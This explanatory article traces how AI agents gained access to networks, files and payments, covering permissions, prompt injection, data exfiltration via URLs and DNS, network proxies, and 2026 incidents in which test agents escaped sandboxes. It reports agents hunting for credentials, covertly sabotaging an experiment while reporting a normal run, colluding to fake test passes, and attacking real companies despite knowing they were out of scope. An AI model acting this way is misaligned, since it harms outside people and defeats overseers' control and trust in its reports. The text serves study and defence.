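# How AI systems' permission to use networks, personal files and money has changed

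## What it means to give an AI system access

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can draft an email but not send it, and explain a bank transfer but not make one. The first widely used chatbots could only produce text. Developers have since connected models to web browsers, mailboxes, file systems and payment services. An AI agent is a model that can use such tools to take several steps towards a goal. Giving an agent access means deciding what it may reach through the tools and what it may do there.

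For a long time, people used the word "agent" to mean many different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Security researchers have since adopted this definition.

### The loop

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the mechanism for developers in Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It goes like this:

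1. The developer's software sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the form that each tool's inputs must take.
2. If the model needs a tool, it answers with a tool call: a structured request for one action, such as opening a page, running a command or making a payment.
3. The software reads the request, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model receives the longer conversation and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

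*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent handles the request "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The software first collects what the model will need, including the user's location, taken from stored notes, and descriptions of a weather tool and a spreadsheet tool. The model generates a call for the forecast, and the software fetches it. The model then generates a call to write a file, and the software writes it. Finally, the model outputs a message that the job is finished, which may be all the user sees. A timer or an incoming message can also start this process, so a person doesn't have to start it each time.

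Permissions take effect at step 3. The model never runs anything itself, so the software can always check a rule, ask a person or refuse before carrying out a request. Developers control this step for most tools, which they run on their own systems. But Anthropic runs web search and page fetching on its servers, where one request can set off several searches before the developer's software receives a response.

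### Able, allowed and meant

It is easy to confuse what a model has the skill to do, what the software and its credentials let it do, and what the user meant it to do. A credential is a password, key or token that makes a computer system accept an action.

An agent can do more than it is permitted to do whenever it has a tool that it may use only in some ways. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent with access to a document need not have the authority to send it to anyone, even if the agent has an email tool. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that current conditions may no longer justify letting an agent act, even when it has both the skill and legitimate access. One of Shajari's examples is a trading program that was tested in calm markets and is now running in a crash.

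Agents more often have permission to do things their users didn't intend, and this is harder to notice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. It had the access to do so, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

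Such gaps follow from the way people use agents. Users state a goal and the agent picks the steps, often working them out as it goes. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the spot or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second gives the outside service a copy of the records. The user's agreement to the goal doesn't show which route they agreed to.

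Rules are also much easier to check than intentions. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) note that software can establish whether a payment stayed under its limit. They argue that whether the payment was what the user wanted can only be estimated, even afterwards, because software cannot observe what the user was thinking and the outcome affects what the user later reports. That seems too strong for simple errands, since someone whose electricity money went to the gas company knows they didn't intend that. The argument holds better for open-ended tasks. In their example, an agent renting a flat for a user pays a holding deposit within its limit. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor halts everything. The monitor works as designed, but the user loses the deposit and doesn't get the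 flat.

### Five questions about any permission

A permission is a rule that allows an agent to take a certain kind of action on a certain resource. "It has access to my files" is too vague to count as one. A permission must specify the resource, the action, how long it lasts, who granted it, and what enforces it.

Reading, changing, sending and spending carry very different risks, so the action an AI system is allowed to take matters as much as the resource it can use. Access usually starts as read-only, which means the system can see information but not change it or act on it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three kinds of folder access in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting.

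It is easy to misjudge how long a permission lasts, because two similar clicks can grant permissions of very different lengths. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can allow file edits without further questions until the session ends. A user who picks "don't ask again" for a command creates a standing permission, which covers later actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. According to Anthropic's documentation, this permission applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project.

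Withdrawing access can be harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that old Cowork sessions kept their folder permissions when reopened. The only ways they found to revoke these permissions permanently were to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act inside people's online accounts, says users should be able to end an agent's authority without losing the account.

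Permission may come from the user, an employer's administrator, the developer who chose the default settings, or the account provider, meaning the bank, shop or other service that runs the account. These parties want different things. Michael and Roesner imagine a developer's rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines. The rule would stop a customer from sending them to a small specialist travel agency, and it would still let them go to airlines when the user never wants their passport number sent at all.

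The question people most often skip is how an AI system's limits are enforced. A written instruction to the model, such as "never delete anything", makes deletion less likely but does not prevent it. Pirch and colleagues observe that text the model reads later can override such an instruction. A rule in the surrounding software is harder to get around, but it can still miss cases. For example, a Claude Code rule that refuses commands starting with "git push", which uploads code, does not catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Some products have a person or a second AI model decide whether to allow an action.

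A sandbox is firmer still. It is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The account provider can also refuse an action on its own servers, regardless of what has happened on the user's machine. Anthropic's engineers distinguish between training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, and the environment, which determines what it can reach.

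### Paying the electricity bill

Suppose someone tells an assistant to "pay the electricity bill". The assistant has to find the bill in the user's email, perhaps download it from the supplier's website, and pay it from a bank account. A careful set of permissions for the errand might look like this:

| | Email | Web | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resource | Messages from the electricity supplier | The supplier's website | One current account |
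| Which action | Read | Sign in and download the bill | Send one payment to the supplier, up to a set amount |
| For how long | Until the bill turns up | Until the download finishes | Until the payment goes through, or one week |
| Who granted it | The user, through the email provider | The user | The user, through the bank |
| What enforces it | The email provider, through a token that only allows reading | An allowlist in the agent's software | The bank |

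An allowlist is a list of the only destinations the agent may reach or actions it may take. The table as a whole is an example of least privilege, the principle that a program or person gets only the access the task needs.

If the user simply gives the assistant the passwords, the resource becomes the whole mailbox and every account at the bank, the action becomes anything the user could do, and the permission lasts until somebody changes the passwords. The bank can no longer enforce many limits on the assistant, because it cannot tell the assistant from its customer. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on keeping agents aligned, warns against this and argues that credentials should express the agent's own authority rather than pass on all of the user's.

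Even the careful version leaves some cases unsettled. The four words don't cover a bill three times the usual size, two unpaid bills in the same inbox, or next month's payment. If the assistant schedules the payment for Friday, the user may change their mind on Thursday. Zhou and Zhang raise this problem for queued messages, where an action can take effect after its approval has ended unless something checks again first.

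### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

The assistant also has to read the bill, which somebody else wrote. The bill could therefore be used for prompt injection, which means diverting an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, signed by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may follow that line as an instruction instead of treating it as data.

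The weakness exists because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Databases can keep the two strictly apart, which is how programmers largely stopped SQL injection, an older attack in which data was mistaken for commands. Because language models have no such separation, David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the weakness completely. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent has, and to limit the tools accordingly.

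Security researchers use the bill-paying errand as a test. In one case from *AutoDojo* (2026), a set of tests for defences against prompt injection, the user asks an agent to pay a bill. The bill contains a message, falsely signed with the user's name, that is meant to redirect the money to the attacker's account. One filter removes the standard version of that message, and the benchmark then tests the filter with different wording. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a banking assistant with a similar attack in the note field of an invoice. Both attacks try to break a rule from Zhou and Zhang's survey: text that an agent retrieves may inform a decision without granting authority. Under this rule, the assistant may use the bill to find out how much is due, but not as permission to pay somebody else.

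Models have become much better at resisting attacks. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try in one standard test, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a hundred tries. The second figure matters more for an assistant that reads email, since anyone can send it a hundred messages.

Such attacks often aim at data exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place where it should not go. This requires only that the agent can read private data and has some way to send it out. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the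 user, nothing about them looked like an outsider's work, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

Network limits can fail too. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file made Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist didn't block the upload because it had to include Anthropic's address for the product to work. Approving a destination means approving everything a program can do there. The engineers' more reliable remedy is to keep secrets such as credentials out of the sandbox, so nobody can steal them from it.

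### Why agents do harm

Outside attackers are only part of the problem. Anthropic's account of auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second model reviews actions, distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions:

- Overeager help: an agent that failed to log in to a service began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.
- Honest mistakes: an agent deletes a branch that it takes for its own, and the branch belongs to someone else.
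- Prompt injection: the assistant obeys a hidden note in the electricity bill and pays the note's author.
- A misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own: in a simulation, a model that objected to an experiment secretly disabled it and reported a normal run.

The last example comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other eleven models did anything comparable, and it did so once. The researchers were looking for scenarios that produce failures, and in 12 runs Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, so the result is better evidence that such behaviour can occur than of how often it does. Anthropic wrote in its auto mode post that it was not then seeing misaligned goals in practice, but had seen real cases of overeager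 help and honest mistakes.

These categories can be hard to tell apart. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 stepped in without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team what it had done. That could be overeager help or a model putting its own judgement above its instructions. The list also leaves out users who ask for something harmful, a category Anthropic added when it sorted the risks differently in May 2026.

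The cause of a bad payment order hardly matters to the bank in the electricity example, because the order arrives with a valid credential each time. A fixed payee and a spending cap limit the damage whatever the cause. Anthropic likewise treats blocking the action as the defence in all four cases. The cause matters more to whoever has to tell bad actions from good ones. A payment to a stranger is easy to notice, but an overeager agent is working on its assigned task, and each step it takes can look like reasonable problem-solving.

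## Access to the internet, from offline models to browsing agents

Cutting an AI system off from the network limits the damage it can do, whether the cause is a mistake, a planted instruction or a bad goal. Long before language models had tools, people proposed running an advanced AI on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with a few operators. Writers on AI safety call this boxing.

### The case for keeping AI offline

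The argument for limiting an AI system's access to the outside world has three premises: a system with fewer channels to the outside can do less harm, its developers can close those channels, and a closed system is still useful enough to be worth having. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the strictest version, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

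Much of the early debate was about whether anyone can really close the channels, since somebody has to read the AI's answers and can act on them. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to show that a sufficiently intelligent system could talk its way out. Yudkowsky played the AI in two private online chats, each with a different volunteer as the gatekeeper who could release it. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although Yudkowsky had offered to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if they held firm. The players had agreed in advance on only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours' talk. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol, and reported having followed it voluntarily in both games. It bans offers of real money or favours, and doesn't count tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words as a win.

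Two games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". The players keep their conversation secret, so nobody else can judge whether the same arguments would work on a trained operator. The protocol also lets one person release the AI and forbids that person to consult friends, whereas a real laboratory could require several people to agree. Tuxedage reported further wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but found the original rules lacking and rewrote them. The games do support the modest point that a system can affect the outside world through the people who read its output. Developers can't close that channel and still use the system.

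Yudkowsky's protocol lists concessions that don't count as a win in the game, even though a real AI could obviously use them to get loose. One is "input-only" internet access through a connection that can send any GET request, the ordinary request a browser uses to fetch a page. OpenAI gave ChatGPT roughly this kind of access in 2023.

Jacob Hilton, who had helped to lead OpenAI's first web-browsing project, questioned how much restricting AI systems' access reduces harm. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he argued that systems need less access to do harm as they become more capable, so light restrictions would give little protection and heavy ones would hinder research too much. His argument implies that the benefit of a given restriction shrinks over time, but not that there is none.

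Hilton also considered the objection that, for some period, AI might be able to do serious damage over an open connection but not break out of a sandbox, so isolation would help during that period. Hilton didn't find this persuasive, but it looks stronger now. Claude needed no special cunning to send cloud passwords to an outside address in Anthropic's exercise, and a network limit would have stopped it. It is less clear how long such a period lasts, since some agents got out of their test environments in 2026.

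Keeping models offline can also encourage developers to use stronger models than they would otherwise need. A developer can often get the same amount of useful work from a weaker model with web access as from a stronger model without it. If the danger comes mainly from the model's capability, the weaker, connected model may be safer. This reasoning doesn't apply to prompt injection, because a weaker model that reads the open web is likely to be easier to fool.

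How useful an offline system is depends on the task. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's first tools, described an offline programming tool that early users found helpful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files. It also made the case for connecting models to the internet, because a model's training data goes out of date and contains nothing about the individual user. For example, an offline assistant can check the arithmetic on an electricity bill but can't look up today's tariff.

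### Five grades of network access

Most products fall between fully offline and fully online. The levels of access below differ in what an agent can read and what it can send out.

| Grade | What the agent can do | What it sends out | On the electricity errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Work with material it already has | Nothing | Check a bill that the user uploaded |
| Search results only | Send a query and read the results | The query, to the search provider | Find the supplier's phone number |
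| Fetching pages | Request a page by its address and read it | The address, to whoever runs the site | Read the supplier's price list |
| Submitting forms | Send data for a site to store or act on | Anything the agent enters | Send a meter reading through a public form |
| Acting while logged in | Do what the account holder can do on the site | Anything the agent enters, under the user's identity | Download the bill or change the payment date |

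"None" describes the environment in which the agent's tool calls run. The model itself usually runs on the developer's servers, so the conversation still crosses the internet.

Search can be more or less isolated from the live web. *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two search settings in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Cached search returns content that OpenAI indexed earlier, while live search fetches pages at that moment. A cached copy can still contain planted instructions, but reading it sends no request to the site, so the site's owner learns nothing from it.

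Fetching a page and submitting a form differ technically in the type of request. A GET request asks for a page, while a POST request usually sends data for the site to process. By convention a GET request changes nothing on the site, but some sites put actions such as "unsubscribe" or "delete" behind an ordinary link. An agent that opens such a link triggers the action.

Whether an agent is logged in is separate from the other grades of access. A logged-in agent that can only read can still see private pages, and if it can also submit forms, the site treats its submissions as the user's.

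### Why fetching a page is not harmless

Opening a web page also sends information to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain free text, such as the words in a search. Suppose a hidden note on a website tells an agent to open a page on an attacker's server and add the user's account number to the end of the address. If the agent obeys, the server can record the requested address, which gives the attacker the number even if the page doesn't exist. A password or a cloud key would also fit in one request.

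Even looking up a site's name can leak data. Before a program connects to a site, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name, and that lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore have the agent look up a name made of a secret followed by that domain, and read the secret when the lookup arrives. A network filter that checks page requests but allows every name lookup does not prevent this leak.

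An agent that can only follow existing links is harder to exploit, because the model can't write the address itself. But it can still leak data through the links it chooses. An attacker could offer a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent spell out a password by clicking. This would be slow and easy to spot.

### How developers opened the network

In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described an early language model that could browse the web. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find text on a page, go back, save a quotation and stop browsing. The software ignored any other command. Web access let the model use recent information, and the saved quotations let human judges check an answer against its sources without researching the question from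 scratch. The judges preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues also noted that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If it did this once by chance, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, would probably make it do so more often. They considered the risk from their own model very low, because it could only send search queries and follow existing links, and GPT-3 was far too weak to get round those limits. They added that developers should face a higher burden of proof as models became more capable, even for web access during training. That rule is sensible, but they didn't specify what would count as proof, apart from suggesting tests to catch bad behaviour early.

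OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without browsing, which many users didn't realise. In *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, Willison (2023) described people pasting in web addresses, asking for summaries, and getting answers that made it look as though ChatGPT could open the pages. Keeping the model offline stopped it from sending requests, but people could still rely on its summaries of pages it had never read.

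Plugins followed on 23 March 2023, at first for a small group of users and developers. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, thought they made the product much more interesting as a general-purpose tool. OpenAI set different limits for different tools:

- The browser could only make GET requests. This ruled out submitting forms, which OpenAI thought carried more safety and security problems. The company acknowledged that the limit reduced some risks without eliminating them.
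- The code interpreter, which ran programs that the model wrote, had no internet access. OpenAI accepted that this made it less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".
- Plugins from companies such as Expedia and Instacart connected ChatGPT to those companies' own services, and could take limited actions when a user asked.

ChatGPT could now act through a partner's plugin, while its browser could still only read. OpenAI released plugins gradually, partly because testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection.

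OpenAI also gave website owners some control by setting the browser to identify itself and obey robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that automated programs should avoid. OpenAI made browsing available to paying subscribers in May 2023 and withdrew it on 3 July. According to CMSWire's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT Bing web browser plugin*, OpenAI explained on its help page that a user who asked for the full text of a page might get it, and that the company wanted to "do right by content owners". Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* mentions reports that the feature had given access to paywalled articles. OpenAI restored browsing in September. The withdrawal protected publishers, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about the safety of web access.

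Meanwhile, researchers were developing agents that could click buttons and fill in forms. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), the researchers noticed that their agent could generate harmful actions on live websites, so they checked every action by hand before it ran. Manual checking works for an experiment, but a product that requires it saves its user little effort.

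Anthropic released a trial version of computer use in October 2024. The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes, so it can work with software that has no special connection for AI. It can also submit nearly any form on the screen, which WebGPT couldn't do because it had no command for submitting one. Without that technical limit, developers had to rely more on approval prompts, which ask a person to accept or refuse an action before it runs.

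OpenAI released Operator, its first product of this kind, in January 2025, initially to US subscribers to its most expensive plan. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's servers. It handed control to the user for entering passwords and payment details, and asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order.

OpenAI was more cautious with Codex. At its launch in May 2025, Codex had no internet access while the agent was working. In June, OpenAI let users turn on access. *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's documentation for the cloud version, attributes the default to "elevated security and safety risks", including leaked code, malicious software and prompt injection. Willison thought it was sensible to leave access off by default and offer an allowlist to those who turned it on.

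ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's ability to click through websites with a research tool that could read many sources and write a report. It could also continue on a site after the user had signed in. OpenAI merged the two products because each lacked what the other could do. By that summer, the company offered consumers an agent at the highest of the five grades and programmers one that started at the lowest. The difference makes some sense, because a browsing agent can do nothing without the web, while a programming agent can do much of its work offline and usually has access to private code.

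### How outbound blocking works

A developer who wants an agent to reach some sites and no others has to control the traffic that leaves the sandbox. Codex on a user's own machine can do this with a proxy, a program that forwards network traffic for other programs. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes its design, and the process goes roughly like this:

1. The agent runs a command that needs the network, such as one that downloads a software package.
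2. The command's traffic goes to the proxy, which accepts connections only from the same computer.
3. The proxy compares the destination with a list of rules.
4. If the rules allow the destination, the proxy forwards the traffic. If they don't, it blocks the traffic and records the attempt.

The proxy can restrict traffic only if the sandbox blocks every other route, since a program could otherwise connect directly. The rules must also cover programs that the agent starts indirectly, because an agent barred from a site could write a script that contacts it. OpenAI therefore applies Codex's destination rules to scripts and to any further programs that a command launches. Enabling network access doesn't limit where traffic goes unless users separately turn on the proxy.

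Encryption makes it harder to set rules about what a program can do on a site it is allowed to contact. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can see which site a program contacts but not which page it requests or what it sends. To allow GET requests and refuse POST requests, the proxy has to decrypt and inspect the traffic. Codex's proxy has an option for this, but it gives the proxy access to everything the encryption was protecting.

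The alternative to an allowlist is a blocklist, which permits every site except those known to be bad. A blocklist offers little protection against data exfiltration, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

Deciding what belongs on an allowlist is difficult. If the list is too short, ordinary work fails. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains may take trial and error, and offers a preset list of about 70 that programmers commonly need. The list includes GitHub, Google and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where anyone, including an attacker, can open an account and store data. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through the preset list, and that these still work. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in such warnings, but its point fits the Cowork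 case, in which documents left through Anthropic's own approved address.

Limiting the type of request helps somewhat. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report contains a command, presented as a way to reproduce the problem, that sends the latest code change to an outside server. The command uses a POST request, so a rule allowing only GET and similar requests would block it. But an attacker could rewrite the command to put the same text in the address of a GET request. An allowlist without the attacker's server would stop both versions.

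### Defaults in current products

Programming agents still mostly start with network access off or filtered. Vaughan lists three modes for Codex on a user's own machine. In read-only mode, the network is off. In the standard mode, which lets the agent change files in the project folder, it is off unless the user enables it. The third mode, "danger-full-access", opens the network and also switches from cached to live search.

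In the cloud version, setup scripts install software with full internet access before the agent starts, and access is then turned off by default. The agent has the packages it needs but cannot contact anyone while it reads untrusted material. This does not stop a malicious package from sending out code during setup.

GitHub chose a filtered internet connection for Copilot's coding agent. *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes how users can add sites to GitHub's recommended allowlist, drop that list for a stricter setup, or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the changes it proposes. The reviewer can then see that the agent tried to reach a site it shouldn't, or that the allowlist is missing one the project needs.

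An agent's capabilities may also depend on where its user lives. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets users demonstrate a task once for Codex to repeat, including through computer use and browser actions, according to its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes. OpenAI didn't initially offer it in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

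## The 2026 testing incidents and the return of offline testing

Developers test a model's hacking skills before release to learn what safeguards it needs. In a common test, called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. With the filters off, the sandbox has to keep the agent from reaching computers outside the test.

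In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, each discovered that agents in such tests had gone online and acted against real people or organisations. The agents had got internet access in quite different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the testers intended | Software packages only | None | The open internet |
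| How agents got online | They exploited an unknown flaw | A misconfiguration had left the connection open | The testers had enabled it |
| How the testers found out | Security staff noticed suspicious activity on OpenAI's network | Anthropic searched old test transcripts | Monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test environment had no direct internet connection. The agents could only reach a service on OpenAI's own network for installing software packages, and they got out through a flaw in that service. This was in effect an allowlist with one entry, and the agents could do more with that entry than OpenAI realised. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before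 OpenAI got in touch.

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

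Many of the agents had started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. But the impossible tasks don't explain why agents took part in the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment. METR found this recognition in the agents' written reasoning, so they had not simply mistaken a real company for part of the exercise.

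METR's three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential material. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They still stand by their conclusions. The earlier events in training were outside the scope of their investigation, so the only account of those events is OpenAI's.

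That account includes several missed warnings. Agents had already used the package service to reach the internet in late May, and an internal team had noticed some disallowed access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

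The research model behind most of the attack had also been trained while agents could use the package service to communicate and get online. OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on, and that the probing was sometimes rewarded. This makes it hard to divide the blame between the configuration and the model, because a mistake in the training set-up can teach the model a habit that it later repeats in a test.

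Anthropic has experimental evidence for the same idea. It deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

### Anthropic's transcript reviews

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six runs, all in tests from an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limit on where it could look for the hidden data. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model did have internet access.

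The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
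- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it had worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

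Two of the three organisations affected by the incidents disclosed in July hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. So a developer can't assume its tests are contained just because nobody has complained.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The prompts had stated there was no internet, and in their reasoning the models kept describing what they found as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), accepting that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the internet was real.

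The evidence for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of real systems, but usually didn't in the middle of the task. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

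To test for recklessness, Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge this but no less likely to carry on. It gave up its original plan only when the results included an explicit statement that the machine was live and on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

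The replays also weakened the most encouraging part of the July report, Anthropic's observation that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself. In most replays the same model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Replays are better evidence than a model's description of its own beliefs, but they start partway through a run that has already gone wrong, so the model may be continuing a pattern. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

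### The UK test

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and no one told them they were offline. Its test therefore helps show how much of the behaviour a false statement about being offline can explain. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers ran a challenge 122 times with seven models in late July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. The tenth of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

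In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI credits human vigilance more than any technical barrier, and says the attempts nearly worked in several cases.

AISI accepts that its set-up contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, and the prompts never told the agents not to use the internet in this way. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Those runs can't be explained by a false statement about the network or an impossible task, so they are some of the strongest evidence in any of the incidents that the model was at fault. It is still unclear how far the agents were treating the people they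 contacted as part of a fictional exercise, and AISI describes its evidence on this as mixed.

The 43 runs weren't independent, so nine in 43 can't be read as a simple rate of about one in five. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort.

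### "You do not have" and "you should not"

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what happened in the UK test "genie behavior". The term suits an agent that pursues what someone asked for by means they never wanted. Testers can help prevent this by stating more clearly what they want, and Anthropic's prompts had a particular flaw.

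"You do not have internet access" describes the environment, while "You should not access the internet" is an instruction. The difference hardly matters while the sandbox works. If the sandbox fails, the description becomes false, and the model has to make sense of the contradiction. It could conclude that the prompt was wrong, or that the websites it has reached must be simulated, in which case attacking them looks like part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 mostly reached the second conclusion. The instruction avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the connection is open.

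The first sentence describes what the agent can do, and only the second describes what it is allowed to do. An agent that has read only the first sentence and then finds an open connection has not been told whether it may use that connection. Opus 4.7 assumed that it was allowed to attack the real company partly because it could reach it.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions and to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope.

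Anthropic tested how much a clear limit would help by replaying the Mythos 5 incident from points close to harmful actions, with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

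These results support repeating a limit during a long task. They are weaker evidence about a limit stated once at the start, which might keep an agent from forming a harmful plan but could also lose its influence before it matters in a run as long as Mythos 5's, which lasted 1,881 actions. The experiment also compared a reminder with no reminder, so it doesn't show how much the choice between the two sentences would have mattered. Better wording can make a limit harder to misread, but testers still need software that enforces it, because some of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and did it anyway.

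### What the testers changed

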